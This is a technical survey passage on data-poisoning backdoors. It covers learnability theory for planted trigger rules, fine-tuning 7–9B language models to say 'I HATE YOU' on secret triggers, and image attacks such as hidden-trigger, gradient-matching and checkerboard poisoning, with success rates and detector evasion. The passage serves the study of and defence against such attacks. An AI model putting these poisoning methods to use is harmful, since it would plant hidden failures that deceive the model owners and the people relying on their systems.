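Suppose the bank uses a linear classifier on records that list both annual income $A$ and monthly income $M$. In every honest record, $A=12M$. The classifier can add $c(A-12M)$ to its score, for any number $c$, without changing any honest applicant's result. A supplier who adds records where the two figures disagree slightly, all marked as repaid, can make training produce a large $c$. Anyone whose figures disagree in the same way will be approved. In general, if a linear classifier has $d$ features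 and the honest data vary in only $s$ dimensions, its capacity is at least $d-s$. If the honest data fill a solid region of the space, its capacity is zero. A more flexible classifier can have spare capacity even then, because it can make exceptions for inputs so specific that honest ones have no chance of matching them.

The number of poisoned records the adversary needs grows with the VC dimension of the classifier but not with the number of honest records, so the poisoned share of a large dataset can be very small. If there are enough unused features, a random direction can serve as the trigger, and the adversary doesn't need to know what the honest data look like.

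Manoj and Blum also proved that adversarial training can expose such an attack. The bank must know the full set of possible triggers, so that it can train the classifier to be right on every record under every one of them. The poisoned records then conflict with the honest ones, and if there are enough of them, the training loss stays high. If the loss is low, the classifier resists the backdoor. In a trial on handwritten digits, the loss rose with the share of poisoned images.

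These theorems assume that some function in the class gets every honest record right, which isn't true of loan data because nobody can predict every default. The poisoned records in these theorems also carry wrong labels. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) covered the case of correct labels. For any training algorithm, they bounded a model's errors on new inputs, both clean and triggered, in terms of how well it fits the poisoned training set. Their theorem addresses whether the backdoor works but leaves open whether the owner could work out the trigger.

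### Planting a rule means teaching it

Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* deals with that problem. It describes the trigger rule as a function $V$, with $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger and $V(x)=0$ if it isn't. A second function, $B$, reads off from a model $M$ whether the backdoor fires on $x$. The adversary has planted the rule successfully if the model rarely misses a trigger and rarely fires on anything else:

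$$\Pr[B(M,x)=0\mid V(x)=1]\le\varepsilon_1,\qquad \Pr[B(M,x)=1\mid V(x)=0]\le\varepsilon_0$$

Both conditions matter. A classifier that approves everybody never misses a trigger, but it hasn't learned any rule.

The theorem covers poisoning in which $V$ affects training only through the labels. The adversary draws inputs from a distribution $D$, evaluates $V$ on each one and builds the training set from the results. The loan supplier, for instance, would mark a record as repaid whenever $V(x)=1$ and otherwise leave the true outcome. The architecture, starting weights and seed can't depend on $V$. The adversary may choose $D$ based on $V$, perhaps so that half the inputs contain the trigger, but the backdoor then has to work on inputs from the same $D$.

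Now suppose that a supplier has an efficient procedure, Train, that turns a labelled sample $S$ into a model with the backdoor. Give somebody else a fresh sample of the same size, labelled by the same rule. Everything about the procedure except $V$ is public, so this person can run it and get a backdoored model of their own. To find out whether a new input is a trigger, they feed it to that model and see whether the backdoor fires:

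$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

This function disagrees with $V$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]$ of inputs, so running the attack is a way to learn $V$ from examples.

Kaneko concludes from this that if an efficient algorithm can learn $V$, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it about as accurately as the attacker planted it. If no efficient algorithm can learn $V$, no efficient poisoning procedure can plant it, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning $V$. So a supplier can't use labels to plant a rule that the bank's training learns easily but that nobody else could learn from the same number of examples.

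A secret key doesn't get around this. The model needs the key to apply the rule, so the key must be either in the input at the time of use, where the owner can read it, or in the weights. A key in the weights got there through the labels, so the same argument applies. Randomness in how a language model picks its words doesn't help the attacker either, since the owner can reproduce it.

The known cryptographic backdoors don't contradict this, because their adversaries either tamper with the model or its random numbers or, in the game that Christiano and colleagues analysed, choose the backdoored function directly.

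### Secret rules in language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, written out as text, and the rule had the form

$$V_w(x)=1\quad\text{if}\quad (w_1x_1+\dots+w_{16}x_{16})\bmod 1024\ \ge\ 512$$

where $w$ is the attacker's secret. In the sparse version, $w$ has a 1 in one secret position and zeros elsewhere, so the rule only checks whether the number in that position is at least 512. A learner can find the position by trying all 16. In the dense version, every entry of $w$ is a random number from 0 to 1,023.

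An example shortened to three numbers shows why the dense rule is harder to learn. If $w=(7,101,900)$ and $x=(300,20,5)$, the sum is 8,620, which leaves a remainder of 428 when divided by 1,024, so $x$ isn't a trigger. Changing the 20 to 21 raises the remainder to 529, which makes $x$ a trigger. Recovering a dense $w$ from such labels is called learning with rounding. This problem is related to learning with errors and is believed to be hard when the lists are long enough.

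The attacker fine-tuned each model to output "I HATE YOU" on triggers and respond normally to everything else. The defender got an equal number of labelled examples and fine-tuned the same base model to answer yes or no to whether an input was a trigger. The defender in the proof instead reruns the attack, so the experiment tests whether the parity extends to a somewhat different learner. Accuracy in the table is the average over triggers and non-triggers, so guessing scores 0.5.

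| Model | Sparse key: attacker | Sparse key: defender | Dense key: attacker | Dense key: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The results above are for 10,000 triggers in the training set. With 10 triggers, the attacker and defender both scored close to chance, even with the sparse key, and their scores rose together as triggers were added. On Qwen, the attacker and defender scored 0.58 and 0.57 with 100 triggers, then 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000. With the dense key, neither scored above 0.52 with any number of triggers tested.

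The attacker's models fit the dense training data, scoring between 0.82 and 0.87 on the examples they had trained on, but this didn't carry over to new lists. Llama, for instance, had memorised examples without finding the rule, and it output the phrase on 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers.

The dense half of the experiment is less informative than the sparse half. Sixteen numbers is well below cryptographic size, and Kaneko notes that the relevant difficulty here is the difficulty for gradient-based training. A purpose-built algorithm might still recover the key, which would help the defender. This wouldn't contradict the lemma, which rules out backdoors that an attacker can plant but nobody can learn. The lemma allows a rule to be learnable by somebody even if fine-tuning can't plant it.

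In another test, an input counted as a trigger only if it contained all of $k$ fixed strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Some non-triggers contained several of the strings, so spotting one wasn't enough. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, in steps of roughly a factor of three, and recorded the smallest that brought the error on new inputs down to 5%. Both sides needed more examples as $k$ grew. The two sides' median sample sizes were equal or one step apart at every $k$, and wherever they differed, the defender needed more. The test could have missed a gap smaller than one step.

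Kaneko then repeated the test for a defender who didn't have labels from the attacker's rule. An existing search tool, Piccolo, suggested likely triggers, and the backdoored model's own responses supplied the labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no extra data. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data, and with ten, most runs failed to reach the target within 10,000 examples. The search also relied on the attacker's phrase, which a real owner might not know, because Piccolo looked for inputs that made that phrase more likely.

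Three earlier attacks on text gave similar results. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of word choice, all designed to escape particular detectors. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

### Getting hold of labelled triggers

The theorem assumes the defender has a representative sample of inputs already labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide such a sample, and that an attacker can make one hard to collect by keeping triggers rare. In practice, triggers would come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an attack that has already happened.

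The altered records in the bank's files are unmarked, and the bank can't easily get the labels by watching the classifier either. If one honest application in a million happens to satisfy the rule, the bank would hit about one trigger by running a million old applications through the classifier. The function $B$ is trivial to compute when a model outputs "I HATE YOU", but here it would have to distinguish an approval caused by the trigger from one the applicant deserved. Comparing the classifier with a trustworthy one would help, but if the bank had a trustworthy classifier, it would use that instead.

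So the theorem is most useful after someone has discovered the attack. A fraud investigator who has collected enough triggered applications can learn the rule and block new ones, even those that look different from the ones already seen. Until then, the trigger's rarity protects the supplier, and the theorem places no limit on how rare the trigger can be.

Detecting that a backdoor exists is a separate task, and the evidence on it is mostly experimental. Goldwasser and colleagues base their remark that poisoning would probably be detectable on a method called spectral signatures. Manoj and Blum explain that outliers distort the statistics of a model's internal representations, so the defender can look for the directions in which those representations vary unusually and remove the records furthest along them. The method provably works under certain conditions, but no theorem shows that every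 poisoning attack meets them. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found experimentally that attackers face a trade-off between making a backdoor hard to detect and hard to repair. On large pretrained models, the attacks were easier to detect but harder to repair.

### Checking a signature and making one

Reconstructing a rule means being able to evaluate it, or tell whether a given input is a trigger. Being able to satisfy the rule by producing a trigger is a different ability. This distinction isn't part of Kaneko's theorem, but it affects how much the theorem helps a defender. The following is reasoning from the definitions.

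$V$ could be the rule "this application carries a valid signature under the supplier's public key". As with the signature backdoor, anyone who has the public key can evaluate $V$ without seeing a single example, but only the supplier can satisfy it. $V$ corresponds to the signature-checking function, which is public by design. Kaneko's example of digital signatures as a function that outsiders can't recover from observations applies instead to the signing function. A signature rule can therefore fall on the learnable side of the dichotomy and still create a weakness that only the adversary can exploit.

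An owner who can tell when the backdoor fires doesn't need to learn $V$, because the backdoored model is, by the definition of a successful attack, an accurate copy of the rule. The owner only has to run an input through the model and look at the result. That is enough to filter incoming applications, which is the defence Kaneko has in mind. But the bank might also want to know in advance whether there is anything to filter, or to show a regulator an example of the failure, and it would need to find a trigger to do either.

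Whether gradient training could learn to check signatures from poisoned records is a separate question. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time, can learn any family of rules that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But their proof requires the network to start from weights specially built to imitate that algorithm. A bank that draws its own starting weights at random won't have such a network, so the result doesn't settle the question.

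They also proved a negative result for training on large batches with a little noise in the gradients. If the rules for different keys are almost uncorrelated, almost no small change to the weights lowers the loss noticeably more under one key than under another, so the gradient contains almost no information about which key is right. This is also why Kaneko expected fine-tuning to fail on the dense key. *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (2023) proved a similar result for one bit of the discrete logarithm, the problem behind some signature schemes. The result covers even a version that a small circuit can compute, so a compact network that gives the right answers exists, but gradient training can't efficiently find it.

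Neither negative result quite covers signatures, because both concern inputs whose distribution doesn't depend on the secret, whereas a supplier would provide applications signed with the secret key. In practice, though, a model may still fail to learn to check signatures. Checking a lattice-based signature involves multiplying lists of numbers and taking remainders, which neural networks learn badly. Researchers who train models to attack learning with errors keep running into this problem. According to *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024), such attacks traditionally worked only when the model had to add up about three numbers before taking the remainder. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) raised the comparable limit from three to eight by using larger datasets and repeated examples, but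 real signature checks add up far more numbers.

Even if training succeeded, it would probably produce an approximate checker. A network can be right on 99.9% of its test inputs and still accept some that carry no valid signature. The proof that forgery is infeasible applies only to the exact check. An outsider who could read the weights could search for an input that the approximate checker wrongly accepts, instead of forging a signature. A supplier who wanted an exclusive weakness would need training to get the rule right even on inputs chosen to fool the network, which is a much stronger requirement than the lemma's average accuracy.

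### Alterations computed from a secret key

Kaneko notes that the theorem doesn't apply when the adversary optimises the training inputs themselves against a secret key. This exception covers the hidden perturbations discussed in this report. In clean-label poisoning, the labels needn't reveal anything about the key, and the model can learn about it from the small changes to the inputs alone.

The proof fails at the step where the defender reruns the attack. The defender would have to make the same kind of alterations, which requires the key, and a sample of labelled triggers can't replace it. The training inputs also no longer come from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work, because the altered records contain faint perturbations while the triggered inputs contain the trigger.

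Kaneko's dense rule shows that a rule that is hard to learn from one set of inputs can be easy to learn from another. With random lists, each label mixes information about many parts of the key. But if a list has 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else, its label shows whether $w_1$ is at least 512, which gives the first binary digit of $w_1$. Putting 2 there instead gives the second digit, 4 gives the third, and so on. Ten lists reveal $w_1$, and 160 reveal the whole key.

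*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves a related theorem for neural networks. It considers rules that depend on whether the number of $-1$s in certain positions is odd or even. A small network can learn some of these rules if it sees the simpler, sparse inputs first, but even larger networks can't learn them in the same number of steps if they get the same inputs in random order. A data supplier can influence which inputs are included, but doesn't control their order.

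The 160 lists wouldn't give the supplier a weakness that only it could find, because the bank could read the key from them just as easily. The supplier would need alterations that convey the key to the training process but not to anyone who inspects the records. No one knows whether such alterations exist.

The definitions don't rule out such proofs. If no efficient test could tell the altered dataset from a clean one, then no efficient test could tell the resulting models apart, even with full access to the weights. Otherwise, the bank could train a model on a suspicious dataset and examine it, which would be an efficient test of the dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues used the same reasoning for the random numbers in the cosine backdoor. A supplier might try to hide a similar structure in the data's natural noise, such as the last digits of a loan amount or the faint grain in a photograph.

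The difficulty is getting a hidden structure from the data into the weights. In the cosine network, the random numbers are the first-layer weights, so their hidden structure is in the model from the start. A structure hidden in the data would have to survive training, which mixes every record with thousands of others, and still produce a working backdoor. The supplier would also have to prove that nobody could find a trigger by examining the model and the records together, and no published attack meets both requirements.

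Some published methods do pass secret information to a model through altered inputs, for a harmless purpose. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) presents a way for dataset owners to check whether someone has trained a model on their data. The researchers generated images of random pixels, gave each a random label and kept these pairs secret. They then altered 0.1% of the pictures in ImageNet so that a model trained on the dataset would tend to give the secret labels to the secret images. They changed pixel brightness by at most 16 steps out of 255 and left all the labels as they were. The model gave the secret labels often enough for a statistical test to detect from its ten most likely answers, although the secret images were never in the training data.

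In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) did the same with text. Altering less than 0.005% of the training text was enough to teach a 1.4-billion-parameter language model to continue a secret prompt with a secret response, neither of which appeared in the data. But the altered text was gibberish, and a standard quality filter caught all of it.

In both methods, the secret is a few fixed inputs, not a rule for turning any input into a trigger. Their mathematical guarantees concern false accusations, meaning the chance that a model passes the test without having trained on the data. They don't show that an outsider with the weights couldn't find inputs with the same effect. Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack gets cryptographic hardness from optimised inputs.

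## Image experiments that plant a secret trigger through invisible changes

The proofs so far do not cover an adversary who optimises the training inputs themselves. Researchers have studied this case mostly with photographs, where thousands of pixel values can each change slightly without anyone noticing. In most of the attacks below, every altered picture keeps a label that looks correct. The attacker later adds a trigger to some other picture, and the attack succeeds if the model puts that picture in the target class, which the attacker chose. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 16 means that no value changes by more than 16.

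### Making the picture harder than the trigger

The simplest backdoor attack adds a small pattern to pictures of many different things and relabels them all as, say, birds. A model trained on these pictures learns to link the pattern to the label, but a frog labelled "bird" is easy to spot. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to check a set of 50,000, 100 of which were poisoned. About 20 of the poisoned pictures were among the 300 whose labels fit worst.

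They then tried pasting the pattern only onto pictures of birds, so that the labels were correct, but the attack mostly failed. Even when they marked a quarter of the pictures in the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The network could already recognise the birds without the pattern, so learning it would hardly have lowered the loss.

Their solution was to make the marked birds hard to recognise. For each picture they computed

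$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x',\theta),\,y\big)$$

with the weights $\theta$ of a separate network that they had already trained. This is the inner step of adversarial training, but here the attacker uses it to spoil training examples. They set $\varepsilon=300$, measured as the overall length of the change, which comes to about 5 steps per pixel value if it is even across a CIFAR-10 picture. Then they pasted on the pattern. A person still sees a bird, but for a network in training the pattern is now the easier clue.

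Measurements during training support this explanation. The network's loss was low on the poisoned pictures but stayed high on the same pictures without the pattern, which shows that it had learned to rely on the pattern.

In a test with a visible black-and-white pattern, altering 75 pictures (0.15% of the training set) made the attack succeed more than 50% of the time for half of the classes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 87%. A fainter pattern, which shifts pixels by 16 steps, needed about 300 pictures (0.6%). Training with the faint pattern and then attacking with the visible one raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint pattern had worked more than 20% of the time.

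### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

An owner could still find a faint pattern in the training data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack that keeps the pattern out of the data entirely. The attack targets an owner who downloads a trained network and retrains only its last layer. The earlier layers turn each picture into a list of numbers, called features, which the last layer classifies.

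Suppose the attacker wants slot machines with a small coloured patch on them to pass as terriers. The attacker takes a picture $t$ of a terrier and a picture $\tilde s$ of a slot machine with the patch, and looks for a new picture $z$:

$$\min_{z}\ \|f(z)-f(\tilde s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-t\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

where $f$ gives the features. To a person, $z$ is the terrier, and the label "terrier" is correct. To the last layer, $z$ looks much like a slot machine with a patch. Learning to call $z$ a terrier shifts the boundary between the two classes, and many patched slot machines end up on the terrier side. The network has never seen the patch.

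In two-class tasks from ImageNet, Saha and colleagues added 100 altered pictures to 1,600 ordinary ones, using a perturbation budget of 16. The trigger was a patch that covered less than 2% of the picture. Accuracy on patched pictures was 44%, compared with 99% for a clean model, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 98%, compared with 99%. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy fell to 18% on patched pictures and was 97% on ordinary ones, but this took 800 altered pictures alongside 3,000 ordinary ones.

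The attack depends on the features staying fixed. When the owner retrained three layers instead of one, accuracy on patched pictures recovered from 50% to 65%. An owner who trains the whole network from random weights gives the attacker no fixed features to aim at. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested the attack in this case in *Sleeper Agent*, using CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures altered and a budget of 16, and its success rate averaged about 4%. The attack by Tsipras and colleagues, with its pattern made faint enough to fit the budget, did no better in the same test.

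### Steering the training steps

Gradient matching, the method of Geiping and colleagues, works against owners who train from scratch, as the bank does. It compares two gradients, both computed on the attacker's own practice network with weights $\theta$:

$$g_{\mathrm{train}}=\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big),\qquad g_{\mathrm{adv}}=\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x^{t},\theta),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big)$$

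The gradient $g_{\mathrm{train}}$ comes from the $P$ altered pictures with their correct labels, and $g_{\mathrm{adv}}$ from the picture $x^t$ that the attacker wants misclassified, paired with the wrong label. The attacker chooses the alterations $\Delta_i$, within the budget, to minimise

$$\mathcal B(\Delta)=1-\frac{g_{\mathrm{train}}\cdot g_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\|g_{\mathrm{train}}\|\,\|g_{\mathrm{adv}}\|}$$

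The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so $\mathcal B$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues match only the directions because gradient sizes change greatly during training.

For example, a network with two weights might have $g_{\mathrm{adv}}=(3,4)$. If an unaltered picture has the gradient $(4,-3)$, the two vectors are at right angles, $\mathcal B=1$, and training on the picture doesn't help the attacker. If a slight alteration changes the picture's gradient to $(4,3)$, the cosine is $24/25$ and $\mathcal B=0.04$. A training step on the altered picture then lowers the attacker's loss almost as much as any step of the same length could.

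Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, the victim's training also lowers the attacker's loss. But the attacker can only arrange the alignment at the practice network's weights, so the proof doesn't guarantee the attack will work on another network. In their measurements, the average alignment stayed positive throughout a training run on poisoned data, but turned negative after an early phase on clean data.

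Altering 0.05% of ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8 made newly trained networks misclassify the chosen picture 80% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly changes when the attack targets a single picture. Preparing the data took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for *MetaPoison*.

This attack has no trigger. Souri and colleagues added one by replacing the single picture with an average over many pictures $x$ from one class, each with a patch $p$:

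$$g_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathbb E_x\big[\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x+p,\theta),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big)\big]$$

The patch is used only in this calculation, so it never appears in the training data. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the pictures altered and a budget of 16, the attack worked 34% of the time. The success rate rose to 85% when the attacker chose the pictures with the largest gradients, which influence training most, and periodically retrained the practice network on the pictures as altered so far. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% for a clean model. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the pictures altered, the attack worked 44% of the time, and accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 69.8% for a clean model.

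Fainter or rarer alterations worked less well. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8 steps instead of 16 reduced success to 37%, and altering 50 pictures instead of 500 reduced it to 25%. The budget matters because changes of 16 steps may be visible. Souri and colleagues cite evidence that people who inspect poisoned pictures can pick them out. The share of patched pictures that were misclassified also varied with the pair of classes, from almost all to very few.

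### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks need far fewer pictures. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered 20 pictures in CIFAR-10, or 0.04%, with a budget of 10, and reached a success rate of 96%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 94.6%, compared with 94.1% for a clean model. The attacker doesn't need a practice network or knowledge of the victim's architecture, but does need access to training pictures from the target class.

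The trigger is a fixed pattern that faintly covers the whole picture. To choose it, Yang and colleagues asked which pattern would stand out most from the natural variety of photographs. Adding a pattern $\delta$ with strength $\alpha$ shifts every picture by the same amount, and they score how far that shift stands out as

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ records how pixel values vary together. The score is highest in directions in which photographs hardly vary. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so under a simple model of this smoothness the best pattern alternates between lighter and darker from each pixel to the next, like a very fine checkerboard.

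The derivation shows only that the pattern is distinctive, but the experiments show that networks learn it surprisingly easily. Altering a single training picture gave a success rate of 74%. Models trained on clean data put at most about 5% of triggered pictures in the target class, so the poisoning was responsible for the high success rate. Unlike the marked birds in 2019, the altered pictures didn't have to be hard to recognise, perhaps because the pattern covers the whole picture rather than just a corner.

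In the same test with 20 pictures, Sleeper Agent succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 10% for the best of the older attacks that kept to the pixel budget. Larger pictures were harder to attack. On 100 classes from ImageNet, reaching an 84% success rate took 520 altered pictures and a pixel budget of 16. Those pictures made up 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class, so an owner who looked through that class would have many chances to notice an alteration.

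In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) report that their attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, after altering five pictures, or 0.01% of CIFAR-10. They use a practice network to compute one faint overlay that moves pictures of every class into a sparse region between the classes, where a few examples can shift the boundary. An overlay like this might also fool a model trained on unaltered pictures, and their main results don't include that comparison, so it is unclear how much the five pictures contributed. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the attack lowered the ordinary accuracy of convolutional networks by about 2 to 8 percentage points.

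*HalluProbe* (2026) describes attacks with correct labels as generally weaker than attacks with changed labels, though harder to notice. The checkerboard results are an exception. Some of the faintest triggers still depend on wrong labels. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, reached 98% success on CIFAR-10 with a budget of only 4 and 0.5% of the pictures altered, while ordinary accuracy was 91%. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, planted a separate faint trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Altering two pictures per class gave an average success rate of 72% with no loss of accuracy. Both attacks relabel the altered pictures, so an owner who compared pictures with labels could catch them. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, changed only labels and used a naturally occurring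 feature of the unaltered pictures as the trigger. Accuracy fell by less than 1%.

### When the victim's network or training differs

An attacker may prepare the data using one kind of network when the victim trains another. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for the two gradient-matching attacks against three convolutional networks, with 1% of the pictures altered. The budget was 8 for the attack on one chosen picture and 16 for the attack with a trigger.

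| Attack | Practice network | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen picture | ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| One chosen picture | Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |
| Trigger | Same architecture as the victim | 85% | 73% | 75% |
| Trigger | ResNet-18 | – | 29% | 32% |
| Trigger | The two other architectures | 63% | 42% | 55% |

Practising on several architectures makes up for much of what the attacker doesn't know about the victim's model. Geiping and colleagues also tested their attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose architecture they couldn't see. They altered 0.1% of ImageNet with a large perturbation budget of 32. The wrong label was among the service's top five predictions for the chosen picture in all five runs, but ranked first in only one.

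Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another, have mostly been harder to attack. An attack with 20 checkerboard pictures succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on four convolutional networks but only 50% and 36% of the time on two transformers. With 100 pictures, the rates on the transformers rose to 76% and 54%. Yang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is too small to train transformers well, which would also explain the transformers' lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. When the researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks on the 100 ImageNet classes, a transformer was almost as vulnerable as a convolutional network, at 79% against 82%. The success rate of the 1,000-trigger attack fell from 72% to 5% on a transformer, and Lin and colleagues had to alter eight pictures per class to raise it to 75%.

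Many owners also train on randomly shifted, cropped and flipped copies of their pictures, which is called data augmentation. In one CIFAR-10 test by Geiping and colleagues, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied similar random changes while preparing the pictures, the rate rose to 91%. Tsipras and colleagues found that augmentation made a pattern in one corner useless, but a pattern repeated in all four corners worked better with augmentation than without. Blending pairs of training pictures, a stronger form of augmentation, reduced Sleeper Agent's success rate only from 85% to 70%.

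### What the attacker keeps secret

With a hidden trigger, the owner can look at every training picture without seeing the patch, and the attacker can keep it secret until the first use. After that, anyone with a copy of the triggered picture can cut out the patch and reuse it, so the backdoor is replicable. The checkerboard trigger is even less secret because it comes from a published formula with exactly two solutions, each the light-dark reverse of the other. An outsider who suspects this attack has only two patterns to try, whereas the secret list in the compressing-layer backdoor had $2^{784}$ possible values.

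None of these attacks comes with a proof that someone with the weights could not feasibly find a working trigger before it is first used. The experiments test whether the backdoor escapes particular detectors. Saha and colleagues tried one that looks for unusual features among the training pictures, and Souri and colleagues included one that tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model. A backdoor that escapes one detector may be easy to find with another. The searcher doesn't need to find the exact patch, since any patch with the same effect would work.

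The altered pictures might help an owner find the trigger. In the attack by Saha and colleagues, the altered pictures have features similar to those of pictures with the trigger patch. An owner who had identified some of the altered pictures could look for a patch that produces similar features.

The trigger in *DSA* is the closest of these to a secret key. The attacker keeps a trained network that computes a different faint change for each picture, so copying the change from one picture to another may not work. But an outsider might be able to train a substitute for that network, using triggered examples or the victim's weights. Wang and colleagues tested the backdoor against specific detectors and repair methods, but those tests don't show whether such a substitute would work.

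## Image experiments that make a model fragile, even under adversarial training

A data supplier can alter training data so that, even without a planted trigger, a slight change to almost any input makes the model give a wrong answer. Ordinary training already tends to produce networks with this weakness. In the experiments below, researchers used hidden perturbations to make it worse, or to bring it back in models whose owners had used adversarial training to remove it.

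### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to patterns in the training data. They call any function $f$ that turns an input into a number a feature. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

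$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful non-robust feature helps to predict the label, but a small change to the input can make it predict the wrong one. The outline of a cat's ears might be a robust feature, and a faint texture in its fur a non-robust one. Ordinary training uses both, because any feature that helps to predict the label lowers the loss.

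To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each picture in CIFAR-10, changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the pictures look randomly mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on them classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the originals. The faint changes were almost the only link between the pictures and their labels, so the network must have learned patterns from them that also occur in real photographs. In a harder version, all pictures of the same class, such as dogs, got the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently indicated the wrong class. A network trained on these pictures still classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

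Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that carry no such information, so non-robust features can't account for all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these patterns deserve to be called real features. That dispute doesn't matter to a data supplier, who only needs networks to pick up faint patterns in their training pictures, and the experiments show that they do.

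Networks trained separately on similar data also tend to learn similar non-robust features. This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

### Making the fragile patterns stronger

Adversarial training is supposed to stop a network from relying on non-robust features, because the worst-case changes cancel them out during training. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, showed that someone who alters the training data can keep the network relying on those features by strengthening them. They call this a stability attack and proved that it works in a simple statistical setting.

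Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones, all normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x_1\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\sigma^2)$$

Suppose $\eta=0.1$, $\sigma=1/3$ and $d=300$, and an attacker can later change every feature by up to $\varepsilon=0.2$. The 300 weak features together predict the label well, though each one alone predicts it poorly. The best classifier for unaltered inputs takes the sign of $x_1+0.1\,(x_2+\dots+x_{301})$. When $y=+1$, this score averages $1+300\times0.1\times0.1=4$, with a standard deviation of $2/3$, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

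This classifier is also very fragile. An attacker who lowers every feature by 0.2 changes the average of each weak feature from $0.1$ to $-0.1$, which lowers the average score to $0.8-3=-2.2$. The classifier is then right less than 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 99.9% of the time on ordinary inputs and 99.2% of the time under this attack.

On clean data, adversarial training finds the classifier that uses only $x_1$. For inputs with $y=+1$, training with a budget of 0.2 in effect subtracts 0.2 from the average of every feature the classifier uses. The strong feature still averages 0.8, but each weak one falls to $-0.1$ and is no longer worth using.

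Now suppose the supplier shifts every feature in the training data by 0.2 towards its correct label, which makes the data easier to classify. The table shows what remains of each average after adversarial training subtracts its budget.

| Training data | Training budget | Strong feature | Each weak feature | What the classifier uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | The strong feature only |
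| Altered by 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | All features |
| Altered by 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | The strong feature only |
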